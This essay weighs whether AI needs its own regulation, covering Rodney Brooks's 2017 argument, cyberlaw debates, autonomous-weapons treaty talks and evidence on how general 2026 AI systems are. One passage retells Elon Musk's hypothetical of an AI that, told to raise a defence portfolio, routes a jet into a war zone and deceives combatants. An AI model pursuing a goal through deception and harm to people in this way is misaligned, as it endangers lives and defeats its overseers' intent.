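# Should AI be singled out for special regulation? The argument that it is not uniquely powerful, and the case for tailored rules

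## What it means to single AI out for regulation

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Laws far older than these systems already cover much of what people do with them. People disagree about whether AI also needs rules of its own. In December 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *AI/ML Is Not Uniquely Powerful Enough To Need Controlling* that it did not. He wrote that AI was narrow and not especially powerful, and that anyone who disliked what a machine did should work to ban that behaviour, whatever technology produced it. Others argue that AI's abilities grow so fast, and spread into so many industries at once, that general law and single-industry regulators cannot keep up.

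*Tailored rules*, or special regulation, are legal duties that apply to AI, or to some AI developers, because the technology is AI. A *technology-neutral rule* forbids or requires a result regardless of the tool used. There are several options between these two, which differ mainly in whom the law addresses and how early it acts.

### From general law to licences

The lightest approach is to leave AI to general law. For example, the US Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to forbid lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status, and added race, religion, age and other characteristics in 1976. As Ellul, McCarthy and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Pragmatic Approach to Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, the Act governs credit scoring as an activity. A lender therefore has to obey it whether a clerk or a learning algorithm does the scoring.

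A *use-based rule* governs what people may do with AI in a given setting. San Francisco and Boston banned facial recognition for law enforcement, but not for unlocking phones. Malta's approach is softer. Its Digital Innovation Authority, some of whose officers wrote the paper on credit scoring, audits AI systems whose owners volunteer. An audit is compulsory only when the authority for a particular sector requires it, as the national health authority did for Malta's COVID-19 tracing app.

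A *developer-based rule* applies to those who build a model, before anyone has put it to a particular use. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company that puts a general-purpose model on the market must draw up technical documentation for it, even if the company doesn't know what its customers will build.

The strictest form of regulation is a licence that a developer must obtain before release. Most countries regulate medicines this way. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to the US Senate an agency that would license AI systems above a certain level of capability.

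More than one of these treatments can apply to the same product. If a bank builds a loan adviser on another company's model, credit law applies to the bank's decisions, and a use-based rule on automated lending may apply too. The company that made the model has its own duties.

Ellul (2022), in *Should we regulate Artificial Intelligence or some uses of software?*, gives two reasons for singling AI out only lightly. First, a rule that covers only AI misses other software that can do the same harm. If a bank's AI must pass a test for discrimination, another bank can reject the same applicants with a hand-written scoring program that needs no test. Second, a rule that covers all AI also covers chess programs and calendar assistants. Ellul observes that legislators regulate aviation but not engines as such, since nobody wants the motor in a wristwatch inspected. Aviation authorities do certify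 aircraft engines separately from the aircraft, but only because those engines will fly, so the example still supports his argument. It fits less well when an engine's maker cannot know what it will drive, just as many AI developers now cannot know how their systems will be used.

### The law of the horse

Lawyers had much of this argument about the Internet in the 1990s. In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, told a conference on the law of cyberspace that its subject reminded him of a course on the law of the horse. Horses give rise to lawsuits over sales, racing, injuries and veterinary care. A student who read only those cases would still learn little about the law of sales or injuries, because the same principles also decide cases that don't involve horses. Easterbrook concluded that lawmakers should work out a sound general law of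 intellectual property and then apply it to computer networks.

Easterbrook's further reason was ignorance, including his own. He expected whatever he knew about cyberspace to be out of date in five years, if not five months, and he thought legislators were most likely to make mistakes when a technology was changing fast. American courts had not even settled how far a researcher may photocopy a journal article, though photocopiers were a familiar technology. Computers made copying cheaper still, which Easterbrook thought might justify more prosecutions, but he wrote that "movement along a cost continuum does not call for change in legal substance." On this view, a tool can be powerful, in that it lets people do far more of something, without giving the law any reason to treat that activity differently.

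Easterbrook's position was less strict than the slogan. He wanted property rights in Internet domain names, which at the time went to whoever asked first. As a result, clinton96.org led to a satire of the president's campaign. Such property rights are a rule for the Internet, though Easterbrook presented them as bringing the Internet into ordinary property law. He also wanted lawmakers to choose starting points that people could easily reverse by private bargains, since the lawmakers would probably get them wrong.

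In *The Law of the Horse*, Lawrence Lessig (1999) answered that cyberspace does teach something general. Four things constrain what people do: law, social norms, market prices, and what he called architecture, meaning the way the physical world is built. Online, software and hardware take the place of architecture. A child who walks into a shop to buy pornography cannot easily hide being a child, so a ban on sales to minors needs little enforcement. When Lessig wrote, a website could not tell a child's request from an adult's. Similarly, a shopper would notice a guard who wrote down her name and timed her at every shelf, and she could leave. She has no occasion to object to online tracking because she cannot see it. In both cases the legal rule stays the same, but the conditions that made it work are gone. The legislator must then change the law or get somebody to change the software.

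Lessig was wary of that second course. A browser that signals only that its user is a minor would keep children away from adult sites. Digital identity cards for adults could do so too, but they might also reveal name and citizenship, and a government could then use them to control much else. He asked that a rule that reshapes a technology be no broader than its purpose. He also did not think that every specialised field deserves such study. In the published version of *The Law of the Horse*, he limits his claim to cyberspace and does not defend the law of horses as a field of study.

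Ryan Calo's *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) proposes a test for which technologies deserve special treatment. A technology is exceptional, on this test, when its arrival in everyday life requires systematic change to law or legal institutions to preserve or, if need be, replace an existing balance of values. Calo thought that prompting a new statute was too low a standard, since dozens of American states already had laws on drones or driverless cars. He thought it too high a standard to require that a technology escape existing law altogether, as some early enthusiasts believed the Internet would.

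Some technologies have led to major changes in law or government. Negligence, the rule that people must pay for harm they cause through lack of care, existed before railways, but railways arguably drove its rapid spread as the ordinary measure of liability. Smallpox vaccination pushed the United States to build up its public health administration, and radio led Congress to set up a federal commission for it in the 1920s. Calo expected robots to require similar changes because they can do physical harm, people respond to them as if they were alive, and they behave in ways their makers did not foresee. Unforeseen behavior strains the law of injury, which usually makes people pay only for harm they could have foreseen. If a useful machine hurts someone in a way that surprises everyone involved, the victim may have nobody to sue. Keeping the old balance between victims and makers might then require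 a different rule, such as one based on managing risk.

Calo's test is whether existing law still works once a technology is common, regardless of how powerful the technology is. A much stronger crane, for example, may require no change to the law of negligence.

Jack Balkin went further in his reply to Calo, *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), and denied that a technology has "essential qualities" from which lawyers could work out the rules it needs. In 1991 people used the Internet mostly for e-mail and exchanging files, and a lawyer who defined its essence then would have missed most of what mattered later. Balkin argued that even the point about physical harm stands out largely because American judges and legislators had already limited liability for the purely economic losses that software causes. If he is right, no one can say once and for all that AI is exceptional. It might be exceptional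 in one legal system and not in another, or stop being exceptional once courts find a workable rule.

Easterbrook still has followers. In *Is AI a Horse or a Zebra* (2025), Jennifer Huddleston would allow special law on AI and free speech only where AI raises truly novel questions or where existing law keeps people from expressing themselves with it. *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues more bluntly that neither the states nor Congress should regulate AI as such.

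In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) gives the fullest recent defence of general law. He finds that technologies from the printing press to ChatGPT have met with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and he thinks the legislation usually goes wrong. Regulators have to guess where a technology is heading. The largest companies have the most at stake in the details, so they tend to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Outdated rules stay in force because amending them has become so slow and so exposed to lawsuits that agencies avoid it. Dickinson would rather let judges extend the old law of fraud, injury and contract case by case, and would keep any new law rare, modest and general. His warning about guesswork is hard to dismiss for a technology that changes within months. But judges act when somebody sues, which is normally after the harm, so his preference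 for waiting assumes that society can withstand the harm in the early cases.

### Writing AI into a statute

Anyone who wants tailored rules must say what those rules apply to, and "AI" is a poor answer. Jonas Schuett's *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2023) sets out six requirements for a legal definition. It should not cover things that need no regulation, or miss things that do. It should be precise, understandable to ordinary people, and usable by courts and companies with the information they normally have. It should also still work as technology advances.

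Schuett judged that existing definitions of AI clearly pass only the last of these. Computer scientists often describe AI as the ability to achieve goals. That definition covers a program that plays board games, which nobody needs to regulate, and arguably excludes a self-driving car that keeps failing to recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal. Other definitions compare machines with human intelligence, which has no agreed definition either. Schuett concedes that courts cope with vague words in other fields, but he considers "AI" an extremely vague term and adds that leaving judges to define it only gives them the same problem.

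Schuett proposed starting from the risk a legislator wants to reduce and defining a rule's scope by what causes that risk: how developers made the system, what people use it for, or what it can do. None of these is enough alone. A rule on every machine that can act on its physical surroundings, for example, would cover vending machines along with industrial robots. He therefore combined them, as in a rule on facial recognition systems that law enforcement uses and that rely on supervised learning, in which the system learns from labelled examples. He read the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act the same way. The draft used the term "AI", but its scope depended mainly on its annexes, which listed techniques and high-risk uses.

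A list of uses is less helpful when a system has no particular use. A *general-purpose model*, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do many unrelated tasks, and companies can build it into many products. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time, though each law sets the cutoff differently. Legislators often base the cutoff on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty begins. It is more precise than the term "AI", but training compute is only a rough indication of what a model can do.

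Generality also makes it harder to decide whom to regulate. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how earlier practice assumed a system with a well-defined task in a field that already had legal guardrails. General-purpose models break that assumption, but the paper still calls the model a poor target for regulation, because customers can use it for so many purposes that a rule on the model may miss the places where risk arises. Reliable testing is also difficult because there is no single task to test. The case for regulating the developer is that only the developer can test a model before it reaches any product, and a fault missed then can appear in every product built on the model.

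### Two questions

The title of Brooks's post conflates two questions. The first is whether AI is unusually powerful. This is a factual question about how wide a range of tasks one system can do, how quickly its abilities grow, and how much harm it lets people do that they otherwise couldn't. The answer may have been no in 2017 and yes in 2026. The second is whether unusual power should decide if a technology gets its own rules, which measuring AI won't settle.

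Someone can favor special rules for AI without thinking it is uniquely powerful, or oppose them while thinking it is. Calo called himself conservative about what robots would be able to do, but he still expected them to need new doctrines and perhaps a new federal agency. Dickinson's objections would apply even if AI were very powerful, because regulators would still have to guess and the largest companies would have even more reason to lobby. Similarly, Brooks's advice to ban what weapons do and leave the technology alone does not depend on how capable the technology is.

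AI's power may still be a reason for duties that apply before release, if AI can cause harm that lawsuits cannot adequately remedy and general law cannot prevent. Lawsuits work tolerably well when someone is wrongly refused a loan or breaks a leg, because the court can order the bank to reconsider or the manufacturer to pay, which gives other companies a reason to be careful. They work badly when the victims are dead or the harm is too large for any defendant to pay for.

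## Rodney Brooks's 2017 argument and his example of armed drones

Brooks's post came at the end of a year of loud argument about whether governments should act on AI before it did serious harm. On 15 July 2017 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX and co-chaired OpenAI, told a meeting of American state governors that AI was "a rare case" in which regulation had to come first. In the transcript, e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, he says that governments usually set up an agency only many years after a lot of bad things have happened and the public has protested. He said this had been bad but bearable with car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and spoiled food, which hurt some people without destroying society, but that AI put civilisation itself at risk.

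Musk also argued that competition made regulation necessary. A company that slowed down by itself would lose to its rivals and have to answer to its shareholders, he said, so only a regulator could make every company pause until the work was safe. As a more modest first step, he wanted the federal government to set up an agency at once to "gain insight", according to GeekWire's *Elon Musk at NGA meeting*. The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* reports that he had told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014 that he leaned towards some national or international oversight.

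Brooks answered Musk two days after the governors' meeting, also at MIT. Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation* quotes him as saying, "Let's talk about regulation of the self-driving system on his Teslas." He added that the people who issued such warnings did not work in AI and so did not know how hard it was to make anything work as a product. The remark about Teslas sums up his position. A car that steers itself on a public road has a known use and a known way of hurting people, so a legislator can write a rule about it.

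Brooks objected to regulating AI research, but he did not oppose all rules. In an essay that September on mistaken predictions about AI, Brooks (2017) praised an article by Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, for its "rather sensible" ideas about regulating AI in use. Etzioni's article included a tailored rule that an AI system must disclose that it is not human.

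The Obama White House had taken a similar line in its October 2016 report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, quotes the report's conclusion that "broad regulation of AI research or practice would be inadvisable at this time." MacCarthy (2023), in *A Digital Regulator Must Be Empowered to Address AI Issues*, leaves out "at this time" when he quotes the sentence, but he includes the report's test that an agency should ask whether its existing rules already deal with the risk and, if they don't, whether it can adapt them. The report also described a "broad chasm" between the narrow AI of the day and a general AI that could match people in every area, in a passage reproduced in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016).

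### The argument in four steps

The December post is short and informal. Set out in order, its main argument runs as follows.

1. The AI and machine learning of 2017 are very narrow slices of the intelligence and learning that living things have.
2. They are therefore not especially powerful.
3. Other technologies can reach the same ends. People went to the Moon and built precise cruise missiles without AI, and they could build swarms of killer drones without it too.
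4. Controlling AI would therefore change no outcome. Anyone who dislikes what a weapon does should work to ban what it does.

Brooks never defends the link in his title between unique power and special controls. Hardly anything that governments regulate is uniquely powerful. Cars have their own laws because they kill people in characteristic ways, and medicines have theirs because patients cannot tell by looking at a pill whether it works. Neither reason has much to do with power. Musk, who wanted AI regulated because it was exceptional, cited cars and medicines as examples of ordinary regulation.

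Brooks could fairly say that he didn't choose unique power as the standard. The people he was answering gave it as their reason for controlling AI, and he denied that AI had it. He could add that car law and drug law apply to products with a known purpose, and that no agency licenses chemistry. That answer works well for Teslas but less well for general-purpose models.

A technology can be powerful even if it works nothing like a brain. The Global Positioning System (GPS) has nothing in common with an animal's sense of direction, but Brooks's September essay describes how it steers aircraft and helps keep the American electrical grid synchronized. He says that if GPS vanished we would be "cold, hungry, and quite possibly dead." A narrow ability can matter a great deal if it is all that someone still needs to carry out a plan.

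The comparison with biology is relevant to Musk's forecast that robots would do "everything better than us", because it matters there whether today's systems have most of what animals have or only a small part of it. Brooks also warned in September that people judge machines as they judge each other. Someone who can describe a photograph can usually answer questions about it, so people expect the same of a program that labels photographs. In 2017 that expectation would have been wrong. The phrase "not particularly powerful" was reasonable that year if it meant "not generally capable". But although each trained system was narrow, the method for making them was general, and the White House report had already described machine learning as "a more general approach to finding solutions for many different problems".

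### What a substitute costs

The post depends mostly on the claim that tools other than AI would suffice. This is true of the Moon landing, and Brooks defends it in a footnote. A critic had pointed out that the Apollo spacecraft navigated with Kalman filters, a statistical method for estimating position from noisy measurements, and called this machine learning. Brooks replied that a Kalman filter doesn't learn from a body of data. He is right on the usual meaning of "machine learning", though the exchange also shows how quickly arguments about AI turn into disputes over what the term covers.

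But we can conclude little from the existence of a route without AI until we know how much effort it takes. Brooks (2026) has since supplied a good example in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, in a passage about rocket launches rather than regulation. He recalls that an analog computer, with help from radio signals, steered the German V-2 missile. Germany made more than a thousand test launches before it first used the V-2 in September 1944, and then fired 3,172 armed ones in eight months. So a government can bombard cities without AI, but doing so took a wartime government's rocket programme.

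GPS had a similar history. The US military wanted it for placing bombs precisely. It began launching the satellites in 1978 and first used them for this purpose in war in 1991, but did not generally accept their usefulness until the early 2000s, after the programme had nearly been cancelled several times.

Suppose a gang wants a drone that will follow one particular car through traffic. With a free image-recognition model, one competent member might build it in a few weeks. Without one, the gang would need engineers it probably cannot hire, and it would most likely give up or try something cruder. Removing the model would therefore change the outcome, even though the drone could still be built. A control on AI would change *no* outcome only if everyone who would have used AI were willing and able to use the alternative. Brooks called these technologies "very fungible", but they are rarely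 equal substitutes for one another.

One reasonable reply is that AI is only one of the things that have become cheap. Motors, batteries, cameras and satellite receivers have too, and Brooks remarks that the early GPS engineers could not have imagined how cheap and small the receiver in his watch would be. A control on AI would leave all of those on sale. Software is also much easier to copy than a motor, so once a model is public, a law may barely raise its price for a gang. Whether controls on AI would work is therefore an empirical question, and the answer may differ between drones and viruses. In his post, Brooks treats it as settled for every use of AI.

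### "Current day AI"

Brooks explicitly limited his argument to "current day" AI, which has since changed. In September 2017 he wrote that no program could understand a page of computer code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Programs that can do so are now in everyday use, and present systems are tested on much harder tasks.

Brooks's January 2026 scorecard reviews the dated predictions he made on 1 January 2018. He had expected some big new development in AI no earlier than 2023, which was about right, but he admits that "I had no idea it would be LLMs", the large language models behind ChatGPT and similar products. This gives some support for waiting to regulate, because a legislator in 2017 could hardly have written a sensible rule for a technology that a man with four decades in the field did not foresee. But it also means that his assessment of AI's power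 held for a few years at most.

Brooks's long-term view of AI was less dismissive than the title of his post. His September essay quotes the futurist Roy Amara, who held that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Brooks thought people were most likely underestimating AI's long-run effect, and were wrong mainly about how soon it would come. So he disagreed with Musk largely about timing, and Musk had a point about timing that the post doesn't address. Legislation also takes years, so if work on a law starts only when everyone can see that the technology is powerful, the law will arrive some years after that.

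### One explicit change of behaviour

Brooks's other argument in the post, which does not depend on how powerful AI is, is that a law is pointless unless it makes somebody act differently. He challenged his opponents: "Show me one explicit change of behavior that you would like to see." He wanted to know who would have to do what, and how that would make the world safer, but wrote that all he had heard so far was "we must control it".

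This was a little unfair to Musk, who had said that every developer should pause until regulators were satisfied, though he did not say what would satisfy them. Brooks thought mathematical proof was a vain hope, because large teams working for years cannot prove even a thousand-line program safe from hackers. A regulator who insisted on proof would therefore wait forever, and one who accepted less would need a standard that Musk had not offered. Musk's proposed agency for gaining insight is easier to defend, since it could begin by requiring companies to answer questions, which is an explicit change of behaviour. Nobody could say beforehand how much safer this would make anyone, but if Brooks's demand rules it out for that reason, the demand is too strict, because nobody could then find out.

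Musk gave the governors one concrete example, which GeekWire also reports. An AI is told to increase the value of a portfolio full of defence shares. It sends a passenger jet over a war zone, then tells the combatants that an enemy aircraft is approaching. Musk stressed that he did not think this had happened.

The law already forbids anyone to do such a thing, so Brooks's advice to ban the behaviour adds nothing here. In the story, no person decided to do it. A useful rule would have to apply to the people who built or installed the system and require them, for example, to keep it away from flight planning or to test how it pursues its goal. Such a rule would require explicit changes of behaviour, as Brooks asked, but it would also be a rule about the technology, the kind he had called futile a few paragraphs earlier.

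Brooks would probably reject the story altogether. In September he dismissed the thought experiment of a machine that converts the universe into paper clips, because he thought a program clever enough to outwit human society would understand the trouble it was causing. It might well understand, but that wouldn't necessarily stop it, since confidence tricksters also understand the trouble they cause.

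Brooks's challenge is out of date as a complaint about the debate, because several laws now require AI developers to do specific things, such as report serious incidents. It is still a good question to ask about any new bill.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Brooks's example was the armed drone. He used the word "slaughterbots", from a short film released the month before his post, in which tiny drones recognise people by their faces and kill them. He wrote that engineers could build such drones "without using anything that practitioners today would call AI or ML".

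A cruise missile is not an autonomous weapon, because a person decides which building it will hit. *Target Selection by Machines*, published by the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at the US military academy at West Point, treats the choice of target as the central issue. An autonomous weapon selects its own target, while a cruise missile or a V-2 only delivers force to a target that somebody picked in advance.

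Brooks could have used better examples. The Harpy, an Israeli drone on the market since the 1990s, circles over an area, listens for enemy radar and dives on the source. The Phalanx, a gun on American warships, can detect and fire on an incoming missile by itself. Machines like these have picked targets by fixed rules for decades, without having to learn from data.

These weapons can do this because their targets are easy to detect. A radar transmits, and little else near a ship moves like a missile. A man in a field or a lorry parked under trees sends out no such signal, and learned image recognition has made it practical to pick them out of video. So Brooks's claim is true of some killer drones and false of others. A swarm that attacks anything warm and moving needs no machine learning, but the drone in the film does, because it looks for one person's face.

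Armies now use AI-guided drones in war. A briefing by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) cites reporting on their use in Ukraine. On a common type, the pilot chooses a target by marking it on the video screen. Trained software then tracks the target by itself and steers the drone to it over the last stretch of the flight, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The table compares this drone with the others.

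| Weapon | Does it depend on machine learning? | Does the machine choose the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile of the 1980s | No | No |
| Harpy | No | Yes |
| Drone that holds to a target its pilot has marked | Yes | No |
| Drone that searches an area for vehicles and attacks those it recognises | Yes | Yes |

A ban on machine learning in weapons would prohibit a drone that uses it even if a pilot chose the target, but would still allow the Harpy, which selects targets without it. The ban might even encourage armies to build swarms that attack anything warm, which would be more dangerous to everyone nearby. It is therefore the wrong ban for people who object to machines deciding whom to kill. Brooks was right on this point, regardless of whether AI is powerful.

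### Definitions that leave AI out

The people who want a treaty have mostly reached the same conclusion. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. Governments have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Their group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems works from a running draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025). The December 2025 version doesn't mention AI in its definition of such a system, which is a combination of weapons and other components that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks.

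It also doesn't exempt a weapon just because a person set the target's parameters beforehand. According to a United Nations transcript of the experts' discussion, officers who have picked out a particular enemy formation have chosen the group of targets, but if they have given the weapon only a category and it decides which objects in that category to attack, it still counts as autonomous. The Harpy, which is given only the kinds of radar to look for, would count.

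According to United Nations records of the talks, Nigeria's delegate praised the wording as functional and "technologically neutral". The US military's definition is also functional. It depends on what the human operator does rather than on how sophisticated the weapon is, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) explains. Sari (2026), in a University of Exeter working paper, quotes several such definitions, all based on selecting and engaging targets.

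Defining a weapon by its behaviour is also difficult. The experts spent two years on whether "identify" should appear alongside "select" and "engage", and the Lieber Institute finds it striking how little anyone has discussed what selecting a target means. A bill in the U.S. Congress covers weapons that can identify, select *or* engage targets without further human intervention. Read literally, the "or" could extend the bill to a missile that only steers itself to a target a pilot chose. Schuett's complaint that "AI" is too vague to regulate also applies to some extent to "select".

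The ICRC proposes to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people directly and those that are too unpredictable, and to limit the rest by type of target, area, duration, situation and scale. It says that AI makes a weapon much less predictable, especially when the same input can produce different outputs. A ban on unpredictable weapons would therefore affect weapons that use AI the most, even without naming any technology, and inspectors would have to understand the AI to enforce it.

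The ICRC's favourite precedent only partly fits Brooks's advice. A protocol to the same convention banned blinding laser weapons before armies used them widely. It defines the banned weapons by both device and purpose, so soldiers may use a laser to measure distance but may not carry one designed to blind. Armies had no obvious substitute for blinding people at long range, which may be why banning one tool worked. A similar ban would achieve less where a substitute is cheap and readily available, as it is for some drones.

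### The talks at the end of 2026

By the autumn of 2026 a treaty on autonomous weapons had wide support. In August the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC renewed a joint call for binding rules, saying the risks had grown, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. In October Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador due to chair a committee at the convention's review conference, proposed a draft protocol by 2028, with fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years. Six days later, 163 countries voted for a resolution on the subject, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026).

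But the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 parties can block a decision. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording changed in the last days of the conference, which ran over into Saturday 21 November. By Thursday evening delegates had proposed "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the term "framework protocol" appeared on the screen, and nobody seemed to know what it meant. At about two in the morning the text still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three the prohibitions were gone and "negotiate" had become "elaborate".

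The experts have two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work on an instrument, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC said it regretted the outcome, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The disagreement resembles the older one about the Internet. Russia held that existing humanitarian law governs these weapons, which is roughly what Easterbrook said about cyberspace. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Most governments answered that the laws of war were not designed for machines that decide what to attack, an argument close to Calo's test for an exceptional technology.

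The Geneva talks show a drawback of Brooks's advice that his post leaves out. A ban on what a weapon does requires armies to give up the capability they want it for. This doesn't refute Brooks, who never said that a ban on behaviour would be easy to get. The United States and Russia objected to binding law of any kind, and their objections would apply equally to a treaty that named AI.

### What Brooks says now

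Brooks is still sceptical about AI, in somewhat different terms. Newsweek's *The Myth Buster* describes his view that language models are masterful "bullshitters" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, because they produce fluent statements without regard to the truth. In his January 2026 scorecard, he predicts that by 2036 companies will surround them with "lots of mechanism to keep them boxed in", which nobody has yet invented for most applications. He expects that the key to uses that are not annoying, dangerous or stupid will be models that can explain which data led to which outputs. He does not say whether a law should require any of this, but he is describing an explicit change of behaviour in the technology itself.

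He takes regulation of self-driving cars for granted. He writes that Tesla's taxi service faces "regulatory headwinds" that its competitors Waymo and Zoox have long been able to overcome, and he counts this against Tesla. He also recalls that Cruise, General Motors' service, was "not entirely forthcoming" about its safety problems, including an incident in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. This is consistent with his 2017 remark about Teslas. He does not appear to have returned to the larger question of whether AI needs its own laws.

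Brooks's most recent argument is about speed, and it bears indirectly on regulation. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, published in August 2026, describes how long new technologies usually take to develop and spread. A research idea needs ten to twenty years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer. Getting from the first mathematical neurons in 1943 to today's language models took about eighty years. Hype moves much faster. A finished product then takes decades to spread, even when it is software, which costs nothing to copy. Linux, for example, began in 1991, and Microsoft adopted it only in 2012. Technologies that reshaped the world's economy, such as electricity in the home or the shipping container, needed more than fifty years of large-scale use. If AI keeps to this timetable, legislators have plenty of time to observe its effects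 and adjust the law.

A reader asked in the comments whether the cycles weren't getting shorter, so that ten years might now bring as much change as fifty once did. Brooks replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, like everyone else in the examples. He wrote that "there is no reason to assume that this time is different" beyond the wish to live at a special moment.

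Brooks's warning about human nature is sound, and he has half a century of failed forecasts to draw on, but it is a weak answer to the reader because it would have been the same whatever the evidence about AI. There was some evidence to discuss. MacCarthy notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, faster than any earlier consumer application. Brooks could reply that trying a chatbot is very different from rebuilding a business around it, and his time scales are meant to capture that difference. He does acknowledge exceptions once they have happened. In his scorecard, he says that SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket surprised him, with launches growing by 38 per cent a year for eight years.

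The time scales also matter less for weapons than for jobs. Fifty years may be a fair estimate of how long a technology needs to change the way most people work, but a weapon, or a tool for making one, does harm as soon as a few people have it and want to use it. The V-2 rocket never reshaped an economy, but Germany aimed 1,358 of them at London between September 1944, when it first used them in combat, and the following spring.

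## How general the AI systems of 2026 are

Brooks's argument began from the premise that AI was a very narrow slice of the intelligence of living things. Whether that is still true depends on what "general" means, and people use the word in at least four senses. It can mean breadth, the range of unrelated tasks a system can already do. It can mean efficiency in learning, or how little practice a system needs to do something new. It can mean competence in the physical world, where animals do nearly everything. It can also mean reliability, or whether a system that solves a problem once will solve it again and also solve a slightly different version. The systems of 2026 do very well in some of these senses and poorly in others.

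### One model in unrelated fields

The most careful evidence on breadth comes from *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in eleven areas of theoretical physics. Each has an answer, usually a number, that a grader can check and nobody could guess. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while an expert in a neighbouring field would need much longer. For one problem, a solver would normally find a paper on a five-dimensional relative of a black hole, rewrite its equations for four dimensions and solve them numerically. This took one of the paper's own authors about a day.

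Chandra and colleagues gave the problems to five *agents*, which are language models that can search the web and run programs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50, at an average cost of less than three dollars each, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Two *open-weight models*, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run or change them, solved 27 and 21. The graders at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but they checked with the specialists and found that the errors were in the human solutions. Each agent went through the set only once, so a gap of two or three problems between agents means little. The agents' breadth is harder to dispute, because Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist has the expertise to attempt more than a fraction of the 50.

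These were calculations by known methods, of the sort that supervisors give to beginning graduate students. A physicist also has to decide which theory is worth studying and which question to ask of it. When a question proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier one that is just as interesting. Chandra and colleagues say that current agents are not adept at this, though they call it an impression from their own work that they can't quantify. Agents have not yet made a notable breakthrough in physics on their own. They have done more in mathematics, where somebody has often stated the problem exactly before the work starts. For example, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, mentions that Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis working with Claude.

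The same GPT-6 Astra also reads old military codes. Carter Church, an engineer at a cybersecurity company, gave it a coded letter sent to one of Napoleon's generals in 1809, in a blurry reproduction from a 1969 French army journal, and it produced a readable text in about six hours. According to The News International's *AI decodes Napoleon's cipher after 217 years in 6 hours* (2026), the model transcribed the marks on the page and broke the code, which are normally jobs for different specialists. In The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’* (2026), Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that people using AI had cracked most of the list since mid-September. Unsolved ciphers are a good test because a model cannot have memorised their solutions.

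SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested an earlier OpenAI model before its release, with the filters for dangerous biological questions turned off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a general-purpose model that could carry out protein-design workflows and reproduce published AI tools for biology. Until recently, a laboratory would have used specialised software for such work.

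This breadth may depend a lot on memorisation. Chandra and colleagues also ran every agent without web access, and the scores hardly changed. Opus solved 46 problems with or without it, although many of them rely on formulas from particular papers. They concluded that the leading models have memorised large parts of the physics literature. A sceptic could therefore say that these systems have a huge stock of other people's methods, and that we still don't know how they would cope with truly unfamiliar problems.

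### Learning games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, made that objection precise in a 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data, or build it in by hand. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had since. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs tests based on this idea, describes intelligence as the ratio at which a system converts information from its environment into behaviour. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

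The earlier tests in its series, ARC-AGI, consist of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver studies a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24 per cent of the second version, ARC-AGI-2, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent on hidden puzzles with a system that ran offline, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

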